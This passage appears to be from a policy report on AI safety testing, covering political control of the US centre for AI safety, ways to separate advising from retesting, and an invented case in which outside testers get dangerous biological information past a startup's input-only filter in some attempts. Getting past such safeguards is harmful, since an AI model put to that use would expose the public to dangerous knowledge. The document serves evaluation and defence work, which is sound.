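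### Political control of the US centre

A government tester can be independent of developers but still subject to political control. In June 2026, for example, the administration halted publication of the US centre's model assessments. Congress began asking why in August. The halt does not seem to have covered everything, since the centre's findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, became public after June. It may have applied mainly to American models, but the administration has not explained it.

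The request that the centre's staff report informally to a White House office raises a similar concern. The two former officials who described the request in November spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that President Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership.

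Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the government should explain such consequential decisions publicly. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press report gives no example of officials altering a result, and a reporting line alone does not prove interference.

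Still, if the White House can direct the staff informally and the centre does not publish its assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether politics influenced a result. Interference could also harm a developer as easily as protect one. Transformer attributed the April removal of the centre's new head partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. A startup that had fallen out with the government might reasonably hesitate to send it an unreleased model.

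AISI also belongs to a government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Access to ministers can help a tester get its warnings heard, but it doesn't ensure the public hears them. AISI publishes more than the US centre, so outsiders have more to check.

Separating the staff who advise developers from those who retest would not prevent political influence, because both groups could answer to the same politicians. A law setting out the centre's duties would offer some protection, and Transformer suggested that H.R. 9363, the bill to put the centre into statute, would help insulate it from such influence. Requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each assessment would help more, because officials could not hide an unwelcome result. Nonprofit testers are another check if they do not get most of their money from the same government.

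### Ways to limit the self-review threat

The simplest protection is to have one team advise the developer and another do the retesting. AISI is probably large enough to do this for most of its work. A small nonprofit would find it harder, and in either case both teams would share an employer whose reputation depended on the advice. Retesters who didn't give the advice have less personal interest in a pass, but colleagues who trained together may still overlook the same things.

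A retest is more independent if the organisation running it did not advise on the fixes. For example, SecureBio could help a startup improve its filters, and AISI could then attack them. The agreement described in Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* already divides testing in a similar way, with the government creating tests and outside companies running them. Scale said developers of any size could take part and choose whether to share their results with the government.

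Changing testers can make results harder to compare. SecureBio's and Reflection AI's refusal scores for GPT-OSS-120B, for example, were different. NTI and its partners point out that a result is specific to the system tested, including its prompts, settings, tools and safeguards, and to the test procedure. A startup could therefore appear to improve merely because someone else ran the test. To avoid this, the second tester should run its own test on the model before and after the fix.

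Having a second organisation do the retest would cost more, but perhaps not much more. In the invented service with twelve evaluators, a retest takes six person-weeks, or £30,000. If the second organisation needed two extra person-weeks to learn the system, it would add £10,000 per model, or £150,000 a year for 15 models. That is about 2% of the service's £7.55 million budget. Finding a second organisation with time available could be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

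The second tester also needs questions that the developer has not seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google and AVERI, an institute that develops AI auditing methods, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. If the technique worked for small developers, a tester could reuse some questions without worrying that the developer had tuned its fix to them.

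Publishing the findings lets outsiders judge how much a tester's advice might have influenced its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, give developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and say whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. The developer would publish its own follow-up saying which recommendations it intends to adopt. These proposals concern companies' internal use of AI, but they would also work for biological safeguards, with tighter limits on the detail published.

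*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes between audiences. Developers may need a detailed account of a vulnerability to fix it. Trusted governments can receive some sensitive material, while the public gets a description that would not help an attacker. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. When the developer is a startup, this should include any advice the tester gave, even if the advice was free.

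Finally, a tester can decline to endorse the product. It can report what it tried and what happened without calling the model safe. If none of $n$ new attempts gets past a safeguard, the true success rate for similar attempts is probably below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. Sixty failed attempts would therefore suggest a rate below 5%, if the attempts were independent and typical of that kind of attack. They would reveal little about an attack nobody tried. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model. Startups will want a badge to show customers, but a dated statement of results is harder to misuse.

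Every test should include disclosure and a refusal to endorse, since both take almost no effort. Using a different tester for the retest is most valuable when the first tester recommended a specific remedy or helped build it, or when the developer plans to publish the weights. Separate teams inside one organisation are a reasonable substitute when no second tester is available.

### A startup whose safeguards fail

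Suppose a ten-person startup sells access to its own closed model and has no biologist. An outside tester tries 60 different ways to get dangerous information past the model's filter, and 18 succeed. The tester explains that the filter checks users' questions but not the model's answers. It says a fix should catch dangerous answers however the user phrases the question, and suggests ways to measure whether it does. The startup's engineers choose and install a second filter.

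The first tester repeats its 60 attempts and none succeeds. That shows the startup has blocked the known attacks, but its engineers could see those attacks when they tuned the filter. A second organisation makes 60 attempts of its own on both versions. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Original safeguards | Repaired safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First tester, same attempts | 18 of 60 succeed (30%) | 0 of 60 succeed |
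| Second tester, new attempts | 20 of 60 succeed (33%) | 6 of 60 succeed (10%) |

The second tester's results show that the repair helped a great deal, but less than the first retest suggested. With only 60 attempts, the true success rate for attacks like the second tester's could be from about 5% to 20%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one method that works, so the startup should repair the filter again and monitor accounts for repeated attempts.

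The startup could truthfully tell customers that two outside testers had examined its safeguards, that the first had advised on the repair, and that the second had still got past them in 6 of 60 attempts. It should not say that either had approved the model. If it couldn't find a second tester, the first could assign new staff, write new questions and disclose its earlier advice, so that customers would know why the evidence was weaker.

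If the same startup planned to publish its model's weights, the tester would have to advise on the knowledge in the model itself, because users could switch off the filter. The tester might recommend removing certain topics from the training data, and the startup would probably ask for a list. A tester that supplied the list would have helped design the fix, so another organisation should test the new model before release. If that test showed that dangerous knowledge remained, the startup could keep the model on its own servers while it tried again.
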